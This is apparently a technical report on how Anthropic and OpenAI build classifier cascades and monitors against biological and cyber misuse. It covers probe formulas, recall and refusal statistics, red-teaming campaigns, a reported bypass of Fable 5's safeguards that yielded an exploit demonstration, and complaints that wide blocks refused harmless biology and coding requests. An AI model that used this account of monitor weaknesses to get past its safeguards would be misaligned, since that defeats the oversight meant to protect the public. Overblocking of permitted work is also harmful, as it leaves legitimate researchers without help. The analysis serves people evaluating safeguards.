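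A bigger gap for developers is that none of these studies scores the response that follows the verdict. They score only the verdict, the category or the confidence. FlexGuard's scoring rules for requests do include a recommended action: a normal answer for scores up to 40, an answer with a warning for 41 to 60, a refusal that offers a safe alternative for 61 to 80, and a plain refusal for anything higher. Ding and colleagues' main results cover only whether the model separated safe from unsafe items, so they do not show whether those actions suited the requests. Checking that would require labels for what the user needed and what harm an answer could do, but a short request often contains too little information for even a careful annotator to supply them.

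## Checking a flag with a second classifier at Anthropic and OpenAI

The guard models in Hu's tests flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless items. Those items were harder to classify than everyday traffic, but no popular assistant could refuse harmless requests at close to that rate. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run a second check on whatever the first classifier flags, so a false first flag doesn't have to stop the user from getting an answer. Both companies use these cascades for a few severe dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons and, more recently at OpenAI, computer attacks. Almost all the published figures on these cascades come from the two companies.

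### Training on written rules

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. It trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the chemical weapons treaty controls most tightly. Anthropic can use this method to create training data for requests that nobody has made yet, and can generate new examples whenever it changes a rule.

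Artificial examples may not resemble what people really type. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on a second version of the system, suggests training on data closer to real traffic as a future improvement.

The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic designed the second version to reduce both increases and to fix a weakness in how the first version processed conversations.

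### Reading the question with the answer

The first version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. But an answer that looks harmless alone can be harmful as a reply to a particular question. If a user asks which of three methods works best and the model answers "the second", a classifier given only the answer has too little information to classify it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. They then built two cascades and compared all four systems.

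| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a second classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

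The exchange classifier roughly halved both the weaknesses and the refusals. Context seems to help with both, since the question can show that an answer is harmful or that an alarming answer is harmless. This approach used 50% more computing because one classifier now had to read everything.

Anthropic describes the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. However, when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop came before any of the new techniques. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade of two exchange classifiers, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

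### A probe inside the model

The final system's first stage is an activation probe. As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The result z is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 3 means about 95%.

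The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, a publicly available Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score that shared opening at 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They average the logit over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger a flag, and they give each token a weight in the training error:

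weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) ÷ sum of exp(z̄ₛ / τ) over all tokens s

In this formula, z̄ is the averaged logit, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. With τ = 1, the value they used, a token scored at 3 gets about 148 times the weight of one scored at −2. The probe can therefore give a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange with almost no penalty, while one confident false alarm dominates the error in a harmless exchange. This weighting suits live use, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

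Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, with the threshold set so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly matching the result for a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The 1.4% figure may be too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after part of the answer had appeared. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

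### Combining the scores

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the text itself. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a probability of harm of 80% and the classifier gives 10%. Their logits are 1.39 and −2.20, so the final logit is about −0.23, which is a probability of 44%. This is far below the probe's estimate but still well above the classifier's, because both count toward the final score.

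Keeping the first score makes sense only if it adds information. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did, probably because the probe examines the protected model's activations while the text classifier examines the words of the exchange.

### What happens to a million exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. These refusals were probably hypothetical, because the researchers call the run a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it.

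| Outcome | Per million exchanges |
|---|---|
| Probe does not escalate | 945,000 |
| Probe escalates, combined score allows | 54,500 |
| Probe escalates, combined score refuses | 500 |

The second check clears about 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the system had refused every escalated exchange, it would have refused 110 times as many. At the 0.38% rate reported for the 2025 system, it would have refused 3,800 per million exchanges.

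The first threshold can be loose because a false flag at that stage uses little more than the computing for one run of the second classifier. Suppose again that a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of one unit and a missed harm as 1,000, and that the extra run counts as 0.001. The second check will also wrongly refuse at most 500 of the 55,000 harmless exchanges, which adds no more than about 0.009 units on average. Escalating a harmless exchange therefore means an average loss of about 0.01 units. If the second check caught every real harm, escalation would be worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeded about 1 in 100,000, while refusing outright would be worthwhile only above about 1 in 1,000.

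A strict threshold at the first stage would also cause misses that the second stage could not correct. The text classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the whole system's recall cannot exceed the probe's.

The 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which used 150 units on a scale where the final system uses 3.5. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the earlier pair of classifiers and 8-fold relative to the first cascade. Escalating only 5.5% of traffic to the same exchange classifier would have reduced compute about 18-fold, so the rest of the saving presumably comes from a second stage that uses less compute. Anthropic says the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

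### Why 0.05% is not a false positive rate

Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries that the system refused, which is a different quantity:

refusal rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Calculating the refusal rate only requires counting refusals, but calculating the false positive rate also requires someone to decide which of the refused exchanges were harmless. Without those labels, the same 500 refusals could come from an accurate classifier or from one that mostly blocks harmless exchanges.

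| Truly harmful among 500 refusals | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.050% |
| 95 | 19% | about 0.041% |
| 450 | 90% | about 0.005% |

The refusal rate sets a useful upper limit on the false positive rate, which can hardly be above 0.05% across all traffic because harmful requests are rare. That is a tenth of the rate assumed for the hypothetical classifier in the example of a million exchanges. Readers can infer almost nothing about precision from the refusal rate, and nothing about recall, because a classifier that refused 500 of the million exchanges at random would have the same refusal rate.

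An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology or chemistry and all 500 refusals were among them, the system would refuse 5% of those exchanges, and a virologist might be refused every day.

Experts could label a random sample of the 500 refusals to estimate precision, and a sample of the 54,500 cleared exchanges to look for harms that the second check missed. Sampling the remaining 945,000 would be far less productive, since nearly all are harmless. A developer has to rely largely on deliberate attacks to find harms that the probe misses.

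### What the attack tests show

In this testing, known as red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight dangerous questions and offered up to $35,000 for a single method that would get Claude to answer them. They estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. One method qualified as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. It took 30 hours to find. No method reached that standard on all eight, so the participants found no universal jailbreak.

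That is a strong result, but the comparison with earlier systems rests on very small numbers. With a single discovery, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, which includes the earlier design's rate of 18.7. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the questions, changed the rewards and gave participants more information about the grading between campaigns. The rates suggest an improvement but don't establish its size.

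The definition of success also matters, because a method that fully answered five questions would not count as high-risk, even though a particular attacker might need only one answer. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it considers them the most likely to lead to real harm. OpenAI's analysis of biological threats supports this focus, since it concludes that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model for weeks or months.

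### OpenAI's filter by topic and then by threat

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the tests and safeguards for a product that can browse the web and run code, describes a different kind of cascade. A fast classifier first checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model classifies the content within a taxonomy of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The cascade covers all traffic and checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its safeguards for that level of capability as a precaution.

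| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Vetted users, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help tied to weapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes it meaningfully easier to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even where the purpose may be a vaccine | Blocked | Allowed |
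| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Allowed | Allowed |

The question about why some influenza strains spread more easily between mammals would almost certainly count as biology. The user would see a general explanation of the evolution involved, because it would be low-risk, but an answer with practical laboratory steps would be high-risk and blocked. The reasoning model classifies the response, so the result depends on how much detail the assistant has given as well as on what the user asked.

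OpenAI tested the two stages separately.

| Stage | What it has to identify | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | Content resembling live traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% | Difficult cases labeled by biology experts |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95% and accepted lower precision. About 26% of the content it flags is not about biology, but these mistakes only send the content to the reasoning monitor. When the reasoning monitor makes a false flag, the user doesn't get an answer, and 35% of its flags on the test were false.

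The 35% figure is a poor guide to live traffic because the test consisted of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI used the same two monitors and repeated these figures without testing them again. It also extended the cascade to outside developers' applications, where it may delay an answer to a flagged user until the monitor has finished, or interrupt the answer as the model writes it.

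### How misses add up

A harmful answer reaches the user if either stage misses it. If both recall figures applied to the same 1,000 harmful answers, the topic classifier would miss 40. The reasoning monitor would then miss 16.2% of the remaining 960, or about 156, and the cascade would catch 804:

combined recall = 0.960 × 0.838 = 80.4%

This calculation assumes that the answers the topic classifier misses are no harder than average for the reasoning monitor. The combined recall would be 83.8% if the monitor would also have missed all 40, and 79.8% if it would have caught them all. The range is narrow because the topic classifier misses so few answers, so improving the reasoning monitor would help much more than improving the topic classifier.

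The 80.4% is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the two figures on different material. It measured the topic classifier's recall on all biology, from school homework to virology. Answers about weapons may be more obviously biological than the average item, so the classifier may miss fewer than 4% of them. It may miss many more if an attacker has disguised the subject.

Both monitors also back up a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse. On difficult prompts from experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety, ChatGPT agent gave an unsafe answer 12.1% of the time. If the cascade missed 19.6% of those answers, about 2.4% of the prompts would still get an unsafe answer past both monitors, again assuming independent errors.

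Red-teaming of GPT-5 gave more encouraging results than the 83.8% figure. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, three contained information of practical use for weapons, and the reasoning monitor would have blocked all three. OpenAI also reviewed 60 examples of successful jailbreaks from a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan, and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. Most of these attackers targeted the assistant's own training, so the results partly show how a monitor performs against people who have not yet adapted to it.

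The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, adapted its attacks using the monitor's design and reasoning, which OpenAI had shared, and found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing the flaw, and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

### Judging again or judging more narrowly

Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage detects a topic, whereas their own screens for jailbreaks. The second stages differ accordingly.

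| | Anthropic | OpenAI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Does this exchange look harmful? | Is this about biology? |
| Second question | Does it still look harmful to a stronger judge? | Which kind of biological content is it? |
| Role of the first score | Part of the final score | Only decides whether to escalate |
| Result | One score for harm | A category with its own rule |

Anthropic's second stage makes the original flag more reliable but no more specific. This is enough if the company intends to refuse everything above a threshold, because the written rules already define what counts as harmful.

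OpenAI's second stage identifies the hazard more specifically than the category flag does. The company can then allow high-risk dual-use help to a vetted laboratory while still blocking weaponization, which would be difficult with a single score. More categories also create more boundaries where the classifier can make mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that experts disagree about some dual-use technologies and says its policy leans towards refusing too much.

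The two first stages also have different weaknesses. Deng and colleagues' hedging experiment suggests that broad topics are easier to recognize than harm, so a topic classifier can have high recall without identifying which exchanges are dangerous. But it also escalates harmless exchanges, such as questions about biology homework. If 2% of traffic concerned biology, OpenAI's reported recall and precision would imply about 26,000 escalations per million exchanges, regardless of how many were dangerous. Anthropic's probe can ignore obviously innocent science, but distinguishing harmful exchanges from harmless ones is harder, and a harmful exchange that the probe misses gets no second check.

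### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, and OpenAI gave it a separate taxonomy of cyber threats. By September, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity shared one design, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

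Astra's first stage uses several topic classifiers, including some that read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them escalates the content. Two classifiers that each missed 4% of relevant content would together miss 0.16% if their errors were independent. Combining them would also produce more false flags, but at this stage a false flag only leads to another check. The second stage is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, the open model that named categories best in tests by Wu and colleagues. It assigns content to the taxonomy and blocks the high-risk parts.

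For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added activation classifiers that detect signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When one of them flags an answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the text resumes, so a false flag causes only a short delay. This design is much closer to Anthropic's probe than the 2025 topic filter was. OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It also trains Astra's own refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that the two will fail on different requests.

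The Astra card includes an outside test with labeled requests, so its results give a false positive rate, which can't be calculated from a refusal rate in traffic. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, used its BioTIER test to compare the protected versions of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests that SecureBio wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
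| Refused, of benign requests | 1% | 4.7% |
| A refusal multiplies the odds that a request deserved it by | about 66 | about 18 |

Astra misses half as many dangerous requests but refuses almost five times as many benign ones. If 1% of requests like these deserved refusal, Astra's settings would be better only if a miss were at least 22 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The test counts evasive answers as refusals and measures the assistant and its safeguards together, so it doesn't isolate the cascade's contribution to the change.

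A user blocked by these systems can also turn to models with weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best-scoring open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous biological topics. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. If that is right, a block by OpenAI or Anthropic may only delay a patient attacker by months.

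## How widely to block biology and cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5

Before any cascade runs, a company has to decide which requests to block and how many harmless ones it is willing to block with them. Anthropic made that decision publicly in June 2026 and changed it three times in the next three months. On June 9, it released a new model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with new classifiers. It released the same model with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organizations that defend important software. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

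### A launch with most of biology blocked

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who want help with risky research, and because its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, its models had to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 did better than specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained it for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a question about viral shells rarely shows which purpose the user has.

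The cybersecurity classifiers covered exploitation, which means using a software flaw to do something unauthorized, and other offensive work such as scouting a network. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the cloud storage company Box, compares the two versions of the model on Anthropic's published tests. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials on the Firefox browser, while Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored zero on every test.

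According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That could still be far more often than on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the cascade refused 0.05% of exchanges in testing. At 20 exchanges per session, that rate would affect at most 1% of sessions. Box adds that the average offers little reassurance to security teams, because they are not typical users. The same is true of biologists, who at launch could expect a fallback on most of their questions.

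### How the safety margin works

Anthropic describes the extra blocking as a safety margin. It means to block biology requests for help with weapons, as well as dual-use requests such as work on molecule design. The margin consists of requests that are very likely harmless but look somewhat like dual-use ones. Anthropic blocks these on purpose too, and allows only requests that are more clearly harmless.

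The margin exists because classifiers misjudge how dangerous requests are. Suppose that dual-use requests start at 60 on a scale of danger from 0 to 100, and that the classifier's estimate can be wrong by up to 10 points either way. With the boundary at 60, a dual-use request at 62 gets through whenever the classifier underrates it by more than 2 points. Lowering the boundary to 50 blocks every dual-use request, but it also blocks most harmless requests between 50 and 60 and some between 40 and 50.

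A wide margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds a small gap is more likely to reach only something harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak as minor if it only unlocks behavior inside the margin, narrow if it unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. Anthropic made the margin for cybersecurity on Fable 5 much larger than on any earlier model.

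In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized attacks to test a company's defenses; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
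| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that existing tools can find; scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; analyzing malicious software | Allow, though some requests fall inside the margin by mistake |

The prohibited category includes some tasks that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic put them there because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. In the earlier calculation, it judged L, how bad a missed harm would be, to be so high that even a small chance of harm justifies a block.

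The calculation can also show when widening a margin is worthwhile. Suppose a wider margin diverts 20,000 more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it stops. If each diversion does 0.2 units of harm to a user, as in the earlier fallback example, the additional diversions do 4,000 units of harm. The wider margin is then worthwhile only if the harmful request would have done more than 4,000 units of harm and the weaker model gives the attacker no useful help. Anthropic hasn't published the ratio of harmless to harmful requests in its margin, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

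### What the wide block gained and who objected

Anthropic's main argument for blocking so much is that it let everyone else use the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company could have held the whole model back until it had a more precise classifier, but this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The wide block is hard to fault compared with that option, because it gave programmers and writers a better model and biologists would have had to use an older one either way.

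The more precise classifier arrived on August 7, 59 days after the launch. A government order kept Fable 5 offline for 19 of those days, so people who had no interest in biology gained about 40 days of use.

But Anthropic had another option besides delay, which was to launch Fable 5 with the narrow biology block it used on earlier models. Compared with that option, biologists lost a great deal. Anthropic says it was no longer certain a narrow block would be enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a dangerous user could gain from the model.

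*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist that Cremieux published in June, criticizes Anthropic's evidence for restricting biology on Fable 5. The biologist complains that the model blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify the restrictions. One of those tests is a multiple-choice virology exam, and the biologist doubts that a good score on it is strong evidence of the risk of a weapon.

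Since the private tests were unavailable, the biologist examined a public set of biology problems from Anthropic and reported several mistakes. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it are mouse genes. These mistakes are weak evidence about the safety tests, which different people may have written with more care, and the biologist concedes that the tests could be fine. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because a block this wide depends on a very high estimate of L, and the company that chose the policy also produced the estimate.

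The biologist also argues that slow experiments limit progress in biology more than a lack of intelligence does. If so, a clever model would help both attackers and medical researchers less than Anthropic thinks it could.

Other users objected to how the block worked in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and some sessions stopped mid-task. The excessive blocking became a running joke, and one observer said the model still refused to explain how babies are made.

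### The August revision of the biology rules

Anthropic spent several weeks revising the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution (the written rules about what to block) and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content.

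In testing by Anthropic, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them learn biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

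The student's question about why some influenza strains spread more easily between mammals shows how hard the new line is to apply. The question is educational, which Anthropic wants to allow, but it is also about virology, which Anthropic still blocks.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* instead described it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right and the new classifier still diverts all professional research, then research made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks, and at least 85% were requests that Anthropic never considered dangerous in themselves. If the September description is right, total fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because research requests continued to trigger them.

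The revision reduced fallbacks, possibly because the new rules allow more, the classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, or Anthropic accepted a smaller safety margin. Better judgment by the classifier makes the model more useful without making it less safe, whereas a smaller margin gives up some protection to reduce wrongful blocks. Anthropic attributes the change partly to better judgment but hasn't said how much each factor contributed.

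The 85% drop in fallbacks also does not show that recall stayed the same. Suppose the old classifier diverted 10,000 biology requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 1,500, which is 85% fewer. If those 1,500 include all ten, recall is unchanged. If the new classifier misses five of the ten and diverts 1,495 requests, the drop still rounds to 85%, but recall has halved.

Anthropic's check on harmful content addresses this problem, but Anthropic describes the result with the word "generally" instead of giving a number. It would be more convincing to run both classifiers on the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and report how many each caught.

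### The June bypass and the stricter cyber classifier

The cybersecurity boundary first moved in the opposite direction. Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

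According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

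Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

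The 99% figure measures recall on a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a different one. The classifier also wrongly flagged many programmers who had never heard of the bypass. Accepting those false flags may still have been sensible for Anthropic, because an earlier bypass that it considered nearly harmless was followed by 19 days without its best public model. A company that expects a similar reaction next time has to include it in L, along with the danger to the public, and will then block more than the danger alone would justify.

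The confusion arose partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below.

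A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same result today would score 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were sound, that technique would also score at or near the bottom of the scale. The scale rates bypasses rather than ordinary requests, but it measures how much an answer adds to what the user could get elsewhere, which a category flag leaves out.

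### Finding vulnerabilities but not exploiting them

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It kept the August biology safeguards but changed the limits on cybersecurity. The new model is allowed to search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model explains that attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code. Requests to write exploits or carry out authorized test attacks still go to an Opus model.

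Anthropic argues that finding a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix it. Working exploits are much more useful to attackers. The new boundary permits much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get, so Anthropic had spent part of the summer blocking behavior it then decided to allow.

The new boundary is probably also easier for a classifier to apply, because it's usually obvious from a request whether the user has supplied source code or a compiled program. In July, Anthropic had intended to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models couldn't find, but a request to check code for flaws doesn't show how hard they will be to find.

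Anthropic says in its announcement that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because some of the old interventions were blocks that Anthropic had intended under the old rules. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times on the same work. If 30 of the 60 interventions that disappeared were on vulnerability searches that Anthropic now allows, interventions on everything else fell from 70 to 40, or by 43%.

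Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly the 60% fall, and describes the change as a response to a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Lost customers are part of B, the harm from a wrongful block, and a company can measure them much more easily than attacks that never happened.

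Anthropic published a test of recall for cybersecurity, but not for biology. Its classifiers scored near-perfectly on a set of harmful requests that covered both the prohibited and high-risk categories. This is better evidence than an unquantified assurance, but Anthropic wrote the test, and the score doesn't show how the classifiers would do on harder examples. Outside testers also tried to defeat the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak of critical severity. In the few cases where they produced a working exploit, they needed a second, less capable model to supply the most important steps.

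Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less defensive programming than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. A language model judged which sessions were purely defensive, so its mistakes affect the comparison. Anthropic says it kept a wider margin than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable in cybersecurity, which raises L.

### Checking the person instead of the request

A better classifier can't resolve every ambiguous flag, because the missing information may not be in the text. An employee testing a bank's defenses and a thief breaking into the bank may send the same request. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and whether they are authorized. Trusted access programs check this directly, which adds evidence that a second classifier couldn't get from the same text.

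Suppose a flagged request about viral proteins has a 1% chance of coming from a dangerous user. If a program approves 90% of legitimate applicants and 1% of dangerous ones, the chance falls to about 0.01% for a user it has approved. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the company should block requests when the chance is above about 0.1%. It should therefore block this request from a stranger but answer it from an approved user. But if the program approves 20% of dangerous applicants, the chance falls only to about 0.22%, and the company should block both. The higher approval rate matters because the attackers Anthropic says it worries about include states, which are better able than most to create a convincing laboratory or company.

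Anthropic runs two such programs. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards that permit biology research and development, while the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants by September 1. The Cyber Verification Program began with Opus and Sonnet models and a single level of access. According to Anthropic, it now has three levels and also covers Mythos 5.1. Applicants must describe their security work, provide details for verification and confirm they have certain security controls.

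OpenAI calls its own program for cybersecurity Trusted Access for Cyber, and in 2025 it planned similar access for vetted users in biology.

Anthropic can approve some applicants quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It suggests that Anthropic looks for public work connected to a specific organization, such as published research or a security firm with customers. But PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Broken Cyber Verification Program* summarizes an essay in which the researcher Andre Boyle calls the program fundamentally broken.

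The criteria favor people who already have an employer and a reputation. Anthropic offers independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of free software and bug bounty hunters only one of the three levels, Defense, though many of them do the same work as corporate security teams. Students and early-career researchers may have no public work to show. Location is another barrier, because Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of US organizations, though Anthropic plans to include foreign partners.

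Privacy rules have excluded some organizations too. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for the cyber program, listed organizations as ineligible if their contracts prevent Anthropic from storing their data. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, which may partly resolve this conflict.

Another way to widen access is to limit what the tool can do instead of who can use it. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without direct access to the model. This works because finding and repairing flaws is a fairly standard job. Biology research is more varied, and Anthropic has not announced an equivalent product for it.

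The biology program may also leave Anthropic deciding which outside drug researchers can use its most capable model while it develops drugs itself. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built its own laboratory and announced in June that it intended to start drug programs. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

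## Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Trusted access helps only users whom a company has checked. For everyone else, Anthropic usually responds to a flag on Fable 5 with fallback, which means a less capable model answers the request. This still gives harmless users an answer while limiting the help that harmful users get. How well this compromise works depends mostly on what the second model can do and whether the user knows about the switch.

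### What the developer receives

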